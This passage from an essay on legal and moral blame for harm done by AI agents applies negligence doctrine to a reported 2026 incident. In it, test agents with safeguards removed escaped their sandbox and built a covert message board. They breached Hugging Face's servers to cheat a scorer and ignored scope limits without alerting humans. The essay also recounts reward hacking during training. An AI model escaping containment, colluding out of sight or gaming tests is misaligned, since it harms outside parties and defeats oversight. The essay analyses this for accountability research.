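At the breach stage, two drunk drivers who expose other people to the same dangers are equally negligent, even if one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. The details of what happened matter more at the proximate cause stage, where a claim can fail because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was unexpected, or the victim was outside the area of foreseeable risk.

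Abungu proposes that courts keep the existing law where it already favours injured people, as in Oregon, where courts in effect presume a duty. Where judges decide duty by examining the details of each case, as in New York, he would have them instead recognise a broad category of foreseeable harm, covering any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent. Juries would still examine the details when deciding breach and proximate cause. In states such as Iowa and Nebraska, where policy reasons can displace a presumed duty, he would allow this only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security.

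Abungu applies this to a hospital agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The developer might say that the error came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. In a state that examines duty case by case, a judge might accept this and end the claim before a jury heard it. Under his rule, the claim would go ahead, but the family would still have to prove the developer was careless.

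The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to taking foreseeability out of duty. They argue that making people answer for harm they could not foresee is unfair, and that it is pointless as a deterrent because nobody can take precautions against such harm. Abungu answers that the foreseeability requirement remains at the later stages, and that deterrence is not the only aim, since injured people also need access to a remedy. He also responds to the worry that developers would stop building useful agents, saying that the rule covers only personal injury and that careful developers could still win their cases.

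These answers are persuasive, but they also show that the proposal is modest, because a developer who can no longer argue to the judge that the chain of events was unexpected can still argue it to the jury at the proximate cause stage. Abungu trusts juries to decide this fairly, but experiments on hindsight suggest that their mistakes may favour the injured person.

### The Hand formula

A reasonable person does not take every precaution against every foreseeable risk. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand put the balance into a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

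B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, defines P more exactly as the increase in the probability of harm when the precaution is missing.

Suppose a precaution costs $40,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $30 million loss from 0.3% to 0.1%. P is the difference, 0.2 percentage points, so the precaution saves an expected 0.002 × $30 million = $60,000 a year. That is more than it costs, so omitting it is negligent. Someone who used the full 0.3% would calculate a saving of $90,000, and might wrongly condemn a firm for refusing to spend $70,000 on a precaution worth $60,000.

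After the firm takes the precaution, a 0.1% chance of disaster remains, an expected loss of $30,000 a year. If no further precaution is worth its cost, nobody is negligent when the disaster happens, so the victims get nothing under negligence law. Hawthorne therefore asks, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties.

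With a new AI system, usually nobody knows P. A reviewer can still calculate the break-even point, which here is $40,000 / $30 million, or about 0.13%, and then ask whether a reasonable firm would have expected the precaution to cut the chance of disaster by more than that. If sensible estimates ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 percentage points, the expected saving was from $15,000 to $150,000, so the reviewer cannot tell from the formula whether the firm was negligent.

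The firm may still have been negligent for not finding out how much the precaution would help. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the precaution would cut the risk by only 0.05 points, and a 10% chance that it would cut it by 0.65. The average cut is 0.11 points, worth $33,000, which is less than the precaution's $40,000 cost. A test that revealed the right figure would, one time in ten, lead the firm to spend the $40,000 and save $195,000, a gain of $155,000. The test is therefore worth $15,500 on average. If it costs $5,000, a firm that neither runs the test nor takes the precaution has been careless, even though its best estimate never justified the precaution.

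Htin points out that B can be as hard to estimate as P. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours that doctors can't see, the effort a doctor would need to check each result "effectively approaches infinity". But checking each result is only one precaution. The hospital could also test the tool on old scans from patients whose later diagnoses it knows, and it can easily estimate what that would cost.

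Ordinary people don't weigh the three quantities as Hand's formula prescribes. Jaeger gave 1,046 participants in five experiments simple negligence cases that described B, P and L in plain language. Participants judged defendants more harshly when the precaution was worth its cost, as the formula predicts. But they also did so as the risk rose, and especially as P rose, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. This effect persisted even when Jaeger told them what the cost-benefit analysis recommended.

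Jaeger connects this with a view derived from Kant, that it is wrong to impose a significant risk on others without their consent, even if avoiding it would be expensive. The view has some appeal when a company profits and other people bear the risk. But people who focus on probability may be too lenient about rare disasters. A 0.2% chance of losing $30 million and a 20% chance of losing $300,000 are both expected losses of $60,000 in Hand's formula, and Jaeger's results suggest that the second would trouble jurors more.

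### A measure of blameworthiness

Hand's formula gives only a yes or a no. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a degree of blame between 0 and 1. They compare what an agent did with each alternative that was open to it:

blame = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the bad outcome was under the chosen action than under the alternative, and the extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent. Neither can be negative. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less an alternative's cost excuses the agent. The agent's degree of blame is the highest result across all the alternatives.

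Suppose a booking manager lets the scheduling agent act on a blurred referral, with a 30% chance that an urgent patient loses his slot. She could have asked a clerk to check the page, cutting the chance to 5% at an extra cost of 2 units. Or she could have stopped all bookings and telephoned every family doctor, cutting it to 1% at an extra cost of 8. If N is 10, the clerk's check gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 and the telephone calls give 0.29 × 0.2 = 0.058. Her degree of blame is the larger of the two, 0.20, for not taking the easier precaution of asking the clerk.

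If N is 100, cost hardly matters, the results are 0.245 and 0.267, and she is chiefly to blame for not stopping all bookings. The formula does not determine N, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect to vary with the situation. It also has no term for how bad the outcome is, so a lost cancer appointment and a lost eye test would score the same unless the reviewer chose a larger N for the cancer appointment. The measure is mainly useful for making a reviewer list the alternatives and state how much their cost should count.

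Blame also depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. If the manager honestly but carelessly believed that the chance was 6%, using her own figure would reduce her blame from 0.20 to 0.01. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the use of probabilities other than the agent's own. If a doctor is too lazy to read a warning about a drug's side effects, they say, the right probabilities are those he would have had if he had read it. A manager who left the developer's letter unopened is in the same position.

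### How hindsight distorts the answer

All these methods require someone to estimate how likely the harm looked beforehand, usually when they already know it happened. People who know an outcome overestimate how likely it was and how easily others could have foreseen it, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgements of negligence, using 76 Stanford students. The students watched slides and listened to a roughly 30-minute recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could hire an operator to watch the river in winter and prevent floods by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. One group heard the evidence as a planning meeting and decided whether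 to hire the operator. Another heard the same evidence as a trial held after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery.

Only 24% of the planning group would have hired the operator, but 57.7% of the trial group found the city liable for not hiring one. A third group also heard the trial, but the judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. In that group, 56% found the city liable.

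The study's participants were students who decided alone, and the trial groups heard nothing about the burden of proof, which may have widened the gap. The two trial groups had only 25 and 26 members, too few to rule out that the warning lowered findings of liability by as much as 20 percentage points. But Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier studies in which telling people about the bias did not reduce it. They also consider that the planning group may have been the one that erred, by underestimating the risk of a disaster that had not happened yet. Even so, a city that made the choice most people would have made in advance would probably have lost in court.

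Other experiments have found similar effects. Kamin and Rachlinski describe one in which students and adults called for jury service considered a claim against police officers for an illegal search. They sympathised more with the claimant if the search had found nothing than if it had found damning evidence, although the outcome has no bearing on whether a search is legal. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that professional judges are also susceptible.

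Htin expects the problem to be worse with AI. Engineers can reconstruct why a bolt sheared and ask whether a competent professional would have foreseen it, but if nobody can explain why a neural network failed, a court may have little except the outcome to go on.

The outcome is still some evidence of how likely the harm was. The Columbia Law Review article *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts have failed to consider systematically what an outcome can show about its earlier probability. Suppose a reviewer who knew only the Duluth evidence would have given a 90% chance that the yearly flood risk was 5%, and a 10% chance that it was 20%. The average is 6.5%. A flood in the first winter is four times as likely if the higher figure is right, so the chance that it is right rises from 10% to about 31%, and the average rises to 9.6%. The increase is legitimate, but the new average is still below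 the 10% at which the operator was worth hiring. It also estimates the true risk, whereas the city could act only on what it knew or should have found out before the flood.

### Writing down what was known

If a warning about hindsight does little good, reviewers need to change how they do the task. In the experiments where people did reduce the bias, they had to state reasons why things might have turned out differently, or list facts supporting other outcomes. Reviewers can build on this by writing down what was known on each date before they assess what anyone did on that date. For the hospital that received the March letter, the record might begin like this:

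| Date | What the hospital knew | What reasonable enquiry would have added |
|---|---|---|
| January, before launch | The agent would cancel appointments, and some referrals came by fax | A trial on 150 old urgent referrals would almost certainly have shown a miss |
| March, after the letter | The agent missed about 3 in 100 urgent faxes | With 200 urgent faxes a month, about six patients a month were at risk |
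| The day of the cancellation | The same, with nobody checking the faxes | The man's own letter had an urgency mark |

The table omits the man's diagnosis because nobody knew about it on any of these dates. It includes the right-hand column because failing to look doesn't excuse a hospital, but entries there need more justification than those in the middle column. For each one, the reviewer should be able to name the enquiry, estimate its cost and explain why a reasonable hospital would have made it at the time.

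Each date then needs a separate assessment. In January, the hospital didn't know the miss rate, and the precaution to consider is the trial. By March it had the figure it needed for Hand's formula. On the earlier estimates, having a clerk check the faxes would prevent an expected £100,000 of harm a month for less than seven hours' work. This calculation doesn't depend on what happened to the man.

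The record should also include warnings that came to nothing. In the Duluth experiment, the memorandum that mentioned flooding also mentioned car accidents and boat collisions. After a flood, it is easy to remember only the warning about flooding. If the hospital received forty notices from suppliers that spring, the reviewer should read all forty before deciding whether the one about faxes should have stood out. It probably should have, because it gave an error rate and concerned urgent patients.

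Where possible, a colleague who doesn't know how the case ended should read the record up to March and decide what to do about the letter. If the colleague would also have assigned a clerk to the faxes, the hospital will find it hard to dismiss the criticism as hindsight.

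## Tracing the failure to earlier conduct

A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may by then be too drunk to steer or notice the danger. Few people would excuse him, because he was sober when he drove to the bar. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing. It bases blame for an uncontrolled failure on an earlier, controlled choice that led to it. So a reviewer who finds that a system could not have done better, or that nobody foresaw the harm at the time, still has to ask what caused that inability or ignorance.

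### Legal forms of tracing

Lawyers in continental Europe call this idea *actio libera in causa*, Latin for "an action free in its cause." Enlightenment writers such as Samuel Pufendorf distinguished acts that are free when performed from acts that are not free at the time but result from the person's earlier free act. The doctrine first covered people who disabled themselves on purpose, such as a man who drinks to find the courage to kill. Later writers extended it to people who disabled themselves carelessly.

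Legal systems differ over how much to blame people for what they do after causing their own incapacity. In Germany, it is a separate offence to get so drunk that one is no longer criminally responsible and then commit a crime. The maximum sentence is five years, or less if the crime itself carries less. The American scholar Paul Robinson proposed instead that courts look at what the person intended or should have foreseen while still in control. Under his approach, someone who drank in order to kill is a murderer, and someone who only should have realised that he might hurt somebody is negligent. Robinson's rule suits an incident review better because reviewers would still judge a careless choice as careless when the outcome was terrible.

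*People v Decina* (1956) is the standard American example of tracing a failure to earlier conduct. Emil Decina, who had epilepsy, had a seizure while driving in Buffalo, and his car killed four girls. New York's highest court upheld the charge of criminal negligence because he had chosen to drive knowing he was prone to seizures.

An English case, *R v Miller* (1983), covers people who learn of a danger only after they have created it. James Miller fell asleep on a mattress with a lit cigarette in his hand. He woke to find the mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. He had started the fire by accident, but the House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because, once he realised what he had done, he had a responsibility to take whatever steps he could to deal with it, such as calling the fire brigade. In the same way, a developer who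 is blameless when an agent first does something dangerous may still be culpable for how it responds after learning of the danger.

People can also be at fault for taking on work beyond their competence. Roman jurists held a mule driver liable for damage if he was too weak or unskilled to hold his team, since nobody should take on a task when he knows, or ought to know, that his weakness will endanger others. Asking for help can be enough to avoid this kind of fault. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor put a catheter into the wrong blood vessel of a premature baby and asked a senior registrar to check it. The registrar missed the mistake, and the Court of Appeal found the registrar negligent but not the junior. An agent that can't tell when it needs help can't stay within its competence this way, so whoever gives it the work has to set the limits.

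English law doesn't usually make people liable for failing to prevent harm that someone else does, but it makes an exception for those who create a source of danger. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a carter left two horses unattended in a London street. A boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and a policeman was hurt while stopping them. The carter's employer had to pay, although the boy had set the horses off. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applies the same principle to AI, saying that a developer that creates a "source of danger" may owe a duty of care to the people it endangers. On that reasoning, the developer could not avoid liability simply because a user took the last step.

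### Culpable ignorance and distant harms

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. He doesn't know the treatment is dangerous, but he would have if he had kept up with his medical journals. Smith calls his failure to read a "benighting act", one that leaves a person ignorant of something he later needs to know. The treatment is the "unwitting" wrong. She focuses on cases where the person knew, when he made the earlier mistake, that he was risking the later wrong.

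Smith asks whether the doctor deserves blame for blinding the baby or only for neglecting his reading. A colleague who neglected the same journals but never treated a premature baby seems to have behaved just as badly. If so, the blindness doesn't make the doctor more blameworthy, though it greatly increases the damages. This gives reviewers a reason to investigate near misses. A hospital that filed away the developer's letter about missed urgency marks, but whose patients happened to suffer no harm, made the same mistake as the hospital whose patient's cancer spread.

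Manuel Vargas objected in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often can't foresee the later harm when they make the earlier choice. In his best-known example, Jeff decides at fifteen to become a jerk because jerks seem more popular. Decades later, as a middle manager, he lays off employees very rudely and sees nothing wrong in it. Most people blame him, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen it. If tracing requires foresight, Vargas argued, it explains fewer of our judgements than philosophers had assumed.

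John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Jeff didn't have to foresee the layoffs. It was enough that becoming a jerk would foreseeably lead him to treat people badly. Matt King would abandon tracing. On his view, the drunk driver is to blame for the risk he took when he drank, and the crash is simply a result of taking it.

Fischer and Tognazzini's reply depends on describing the harm broadly, so it has the same weakness as the argument that every harm AI does is foreseeable because AI is unpredictable. The reply works if the description is narrow enough to have guided someone at the time. A developer that rewards an agent for passing tests by cheating can foresee that the agent will take forbidden shortcuts when a task is hard, and can act on that. A developer that foresees only that the agent may one day cause harm has nothing to act on. With King's version, a reviewer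 can often reach the same answer with less effort by going directly to the earlier decision and assessing how risky it was.

People often make the earlier choice in ignorance too. Suppose the doctor skipped the journals because he wrongly believed that they contained nothing new. The philosopher Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that the doctor is then to blame only if his ignorance traces back, perhaps through several earlier mistakes, to an occasion when he knowingly did wrong. Such occasions are rare and hard to identify, so Rosen concluded that we can seldom be confident that anyone is to blame. Negligence law avoids this search by asking what a reasonable person would have found out, and a reviewer judging a company should ask the same question.

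### What a tracing claim must show

A sound tracing claim has four parts:

1. The party made an identifiable choice at an earlier date, when it was able to choose differently.
2. The choice was careless, given what the party knew or should have found out by then.
3. A reasonable person would have seen that it risked a later failure of this kind.
4. The failure probably would not have happened without it.

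The fourth part often needs an experiment. Suppose a developer rewarded the hospital's scheduling agent for filling clinics quickly, and the agent now cancels without opening the referral letter in 4% of cases. The developer retrains a copy without the reward, and it skips the letter in only 1%. If the reward never prevented a mistake, it caused three in every four of these cancellations, so it probably caused any given one. If the retrained copy had skipped the letter in 2.5% of cases, the reward would have caused only three in every eight, too few to say that it probably caused any given one.

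The search backwards stops at choices that were reasonable when the party made them. Buying a car was a cause of Decina's crash, but it was not careless if he could still decide each morning whether to drive. Similarly, a company's decision to build powerful AI is a cause of everything its systems do, so even if that decision was wrong, it can't explain why one incident was more culpable than another. A reviewer should work back from the failure one decision at a time, and be able to say who made each one, when, and what they could have done instead.

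In AI development, five kinds of earlier choice deserve attention.

| Earlier choice | How it can lead to the later failure | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Training that rewards the wrong behaviour | The system learns to reach its goal by forbidden means | Reward rules, training records and any audits of them |
| Release beyond tested ability | The system gets work that nobody has shown it can do | Test reports, set beside the actual use |
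| Reduced safeguards | Nothing blocks an action that the normal product would refuse | Who removed them, for what reason, and what replaced them |
| Unheeded alerts | A known fault stays in place | The full alert log and the response to each entry |
| No means to notice or stop | A small failure continues until an outsider finds it | Time from the first sign to the shutdown, and results of drills |

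All except release played a part in the most closely documented AI incident so far.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI gave its account of its own decisions in a technical report published on 26 August. The same day, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It concentrates on what the agents did from 7 to 13 July and does not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the evidence about those comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

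The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had removed the safeguards its products use to block dangerous hacking tasks, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. That was a good reason, but safety then depended on keeping the agents isolated. They had no direct internet access and could get software only through an internal service.

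Many of the tasks were also impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI gave some agents far larger budgets for reasoning than its products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start probing its surroundings.

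Training had encouraged this. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way to read the original, copied it, and received the reward. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often, especially when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken.

OpenAI discovered these patterns only when it reviewed its records after the breach, so it did not knowingly reward them. But it had studied such cheating, known as reward hacking, for about a decade. It was also already monitoring the written reasoning of its coding agents, though it paid less attention to research work. OpenAI therefore resembles Smith's doctor, who could have opened the journal. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before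 the agents broke into Hugging Face. This supports the claim that better monitoring would have mattered, but the evidence is weaker because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for.

### Two warnings in May and June

On 8 May, an agent in training could not complete a task because the files it needed were online. It tried to reach the internet through the internal software service and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet.

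At about that time, an internal team noticed some instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI's report doesn't mention whom the team told or whether anyone acted. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to get online. OpenAI's report supports the slightly weaker claim that the team had seen the forbidden access, which it might have noticed without knowing about the flaw.

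Even so, the team had seen agents get past a barrier meant to contain them. It had no reason to predict an attack on another company, but a reasonable team would have told the security staff and tried to find out how the agents got out. Both steps would have taken little effort. They might also have changed the research model, because OpenAI trained it during the period when agents had the message board and internet access.

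The second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and it continued.

The responders knew that agents with hacking skills and few safeguards were moving through a network they were not supposed to explore, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the responders had evidence that day of harm outside the company. A pause would probably have caused little disruption, since OpenAI stopped cyber tests about a week later and restarted them within days. On that evidence, letting the run continue was careless. An on-call engineer who had never heard about the May sighting deserves much less criticism than the company, which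 had no reliable way to pass that information on.

However, the link between this decision and the breach is weaker than it looks. The attackers came from tests that OpenAI launched after 7 July, not from the run that the staff left going in June. OpenAI had already replaced the software service and erased the old messages before it launched those tests. Stopping the June run would have prevented the breach only if a resulting inquiry had led OpenAI to change how it restarted its tests.

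### The restart and the breach

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the software service crashed it. Responders investigating the outage found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, installed a fresh copy, closed the known weaknesses and reported the flaw to the manufacturer. OpenAI restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered, although responders had identified the board on 27 June.

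Unlike Miller, OpenAI responded to the danger, by closing the known holes. Its best defence is that the agents next escaped through a different flaw, which nobody knew about. But by 7 July it had seen agents discover an unknown flaw in the same service, and it was about to give a new group of skilled agents access to that software. A reasonable developer would have expected them to find another way out. Closing the known holes protected only against a repetition, but keeping the tests stopped until there was a second barrier, or until someone was watching the agents' reasoning, would have protected against both flaws.

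The case for tracing the failure to an earlier decision by OpenAI is strongest for the restart. By then OpenAI knew more than it had in May or June, it could have delayed instead, and the breach could not have happened as it did without the restart.

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and set up a new message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. It shut the agents out on 13 July.

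OpenAI's report records no internal alert during those days. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged activity inside OpenAI, where agents were by then attacking the company's own systems. On 20 July, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, the two companies compared evidence and realised that OpenAI's agents had carried out the breach.

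The late discovery shows how little OpenAI could see, though it didn't cause the breach. The attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI took nine days to connect it with its agents. The victim had ended the attack a week before OpenAI made the connection. Since the breach, OpenAI has started building tools that let responders shut down a whole class of tests quickly. It could have built them before running hacking tests with thousands of agents at once.

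### What the agents' reasoning showed

The models write out their reasoning as they work, which is direct evidence of which facts they considered. In the samples that Wijk and colleagues checked, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

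Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the rest of the attack. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed credentials.

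The agents mainly wanted to cheat on the test. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI did not use such a scorer, and the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

This evidence makes it hard to explain the breach as an inability to recognise the boundary. The agents had the relevant facts in their reasoning and acted against them, so the failure was mainly one of propensity. Whether a system that reasons like this can itself deserve blame is a separate question. The findings are also limited because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search most of the transcripts.

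OpenAI's own experiments support the same conclusion. After the breach, it built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. In a preliminary result, the rate fell to less than 1% of the baseline with the software and instructions of Codex, the company's coding agent, compared with the lighter, generic instructions it gives research models. Both comparisons changed the software as well as the instructions, so they don't show how much the instructions alone reduced the rate.

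OpenAI did not have these figures in July, but it already gave Codex instructions meant to keep it within bounds. Giving the test agents similar instructions would have taken almost no effort. It might have lowered their scores a little, but an agent can stay off the internet and still attack the program it has been assigned. It is less certain that better instructions would have prevented the breach. Reducing the 700 attackers a hundredfold would still have left seven. Those seven might have failed, since the attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing discoveries, but it is also possible that one agent would have been enough.

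### Hindsight and the critics

OpenAI says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It is still reviewing how it responds to signs of misbehaviour during training and testing.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports more bluntly that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. In OpenAI's report, The Next Web considers the dates the most interesting part and the finding about training the most uncomfortable.

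Judging the two warnings risks hindsight bias, because they stand out now that we know what followed. OpenAI has not published how many other alerts its staff handled in those weeks. If there were hundreds, and most were harmless, the sighting in May may have looked unremarkable. A fair reviewer would ask to see all the alerts, just as they would ask to see all forty of the hospital's supplier notices.

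That defence is much weaker for the restart. By then OpenAI had opened a security investigation and found that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure, so the signal was no longer hard to pick out from others. A colleague who read the record up to 7 July, without knowing about Hugging Face, would probably have asked what would happen if the agents found a second flaw.

### The lawsuit and the official inquiries

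On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI's operating company and its affiliated foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint relies on a California computer crime law that covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST wants the court to order OpenAI to prevent further hacking by its agents, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

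The complaint also cites a California law, in force since 1 January 2026, that bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes the most obvious reply to a tracing argument, that the agents acted on their own, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The company apparently learned only on 20 July that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, so LASST must rely on what it knew earlier. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the suit does this by accusing OpenAI of failing to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were out of control.

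The May sighting, the June alert and the July takeover are evidence for that accusation. They show that OpenAI knew agents were breaking out of their environment, but not that it knew they would enter another company's computers. A court may decide that knowing about the breakouts is enough, and a negligence claim would need to show only that OpenAI should have foreseen the risk. LASST may also have to explain how a law about harm "to the plaintiff" applies when the agents hacked Hugging Face and not LASST.

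State officials had begun to act before the lawsuit. In early August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). These records may show who learned of the May sighting, which is not clear from OpenAI's report. Later that month, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. The state is investigating whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight violated consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

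California opened an investigation in September and announced its own subpoena on 1 October. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the US Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly looking into OpenAI and other developers. By 30 September, OpenAI had also notified 100 other organisations of misbehaviour by its models, including cases where the models bypassed security controls or may have disrupted an online service. If OpenAI knew of some of these cases before July, they would strengthen the argument that it should have foreseen harm to outsiders. Cases it discovered later would show how widespread the problem was, but not that OpenAI knew about it in time.

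European rules may not cover most of the incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a developer puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, so its smaller part in the attack may still have to be reported.

Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, also served an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2 November 2026). A subpoena does not determine fault, and the state inquiries were still at that stage.

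## Deciding whether the system itself can be blamed

The hospital's scheduling agent cancelled an appointment without opening a referral letter it could read. A human clerk who did that would be at fault. Calling it the agent's own fault goes further than saying it malfunctioned, because it assumes that software can deserve blame. Drivers curse cars that won't start without seriously thinking the car has wronged them.

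### What blame requires of its target

Blame usually requires control and knowledge. Many philosophers add that whoever is blamed must respond to reasons, and some that they must be able to feel or to take part in moral relationships. Tests can produce evidence about a system's control, understanding and responsiveness to reasons, but there is no accepted test for whether it can feel.

Control in the everyday sense is the easiest to check. The replays show that the agent could have opened the letter and usually does when instructed to. It is harder to tell whether that control was the agent's own. Its developer shaped its dispositions in training, and some philosophers would compare it to a person whose values were implanted by a hypnotist. The standard reply is that nobody chooses their upbringing either. That reply is weaker for a commercial agent because a developer, unlike a parent, can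 inspect the result and change it before release.

A tester can check the agent's understanding by asking what may happen to a man with suspected bowel cancer who waits nine weeks, then rewording the question to see whether it still answers correctly. Current models usually do, but people disagree about what that proves. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Anyone persuaded by Searle will say that the agent doesn't understand either, however well it answers. Others think understanding is simply a reliable ability to use information, in which case enough tests could establish it. Even by that standard, the evidence for today's agents is mixed, since they often receive a warning and continue anyway.

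In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza divide responsiveness into recognising reasons and acting on them. They require an agent to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular, intelligible pattern. Their requirement for acting on reasons is much weaker, and is met if the process behind the action would respond to a good enough reason in some situation. An agent that finds the mark in 14 of 200 runs, and in 192 after one sentence is added, seems to meet this second requirement, but it may be responding to the added instruction rather than to the patient's need.

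A reviewer can separate the two. According to Baum and colleagues, a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. So the reviewer could add a note to the diary that the patient may have cancer, without telling the agent to act on it. If cancellations fell from 186 in 200 runs to 40, while an equally long note about parking left them at 184, the agent would be responding to a fact about the patient. Baum and colleagues also distinguish reasons close to an action from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to each reason to brake or merge and still ignore its owner's plan to arrive safely, not just quickly. An agent that fills every slot at a cancer clinic but does not respond to the clinic's purpose has the same defect.

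The most disputed condition for blaming a system is that it can feel. P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that blame expresses attitudes such as resentment, which belong in relationships between people, and that we suspend these attitudes towards anyone we merely manage or treat. On one reading of this view, blame is pointless if its target can't feel guilt or care what anyone thinks of it. A language model's apology is poor evidence of whether it has such feelings, because the model learned from human writing, which is full of apologies.

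Nguyen and colleagues argue in *No One to Blame* that AI systems can't be blamed because they lack consciousness, any concept of punishment and the ability to learn from sanctions, and that better engineering can't change this. Their evidence is a literature review and 27 interviews with AI professionals, one of whom compared blaming an AI to suing a dog that bites. They didn't test any system for these incapacities. Consciousness is an open philosophical question, but one could readily test whether a model can reason about punishment. Developers do change a system's behaviour after it goes wrong, though it is arguable whether the system has then learned from a sanction or its developer has simply altered it.

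Replays can help show that the agent had control, and sometimes that it could respond to reasons, but no incident review will settle the disputes about understanding and feeling. A reviewer therefore has no good basis for declaring either that the agent deserves blame or that no machine ever could.

### The responsibility gap

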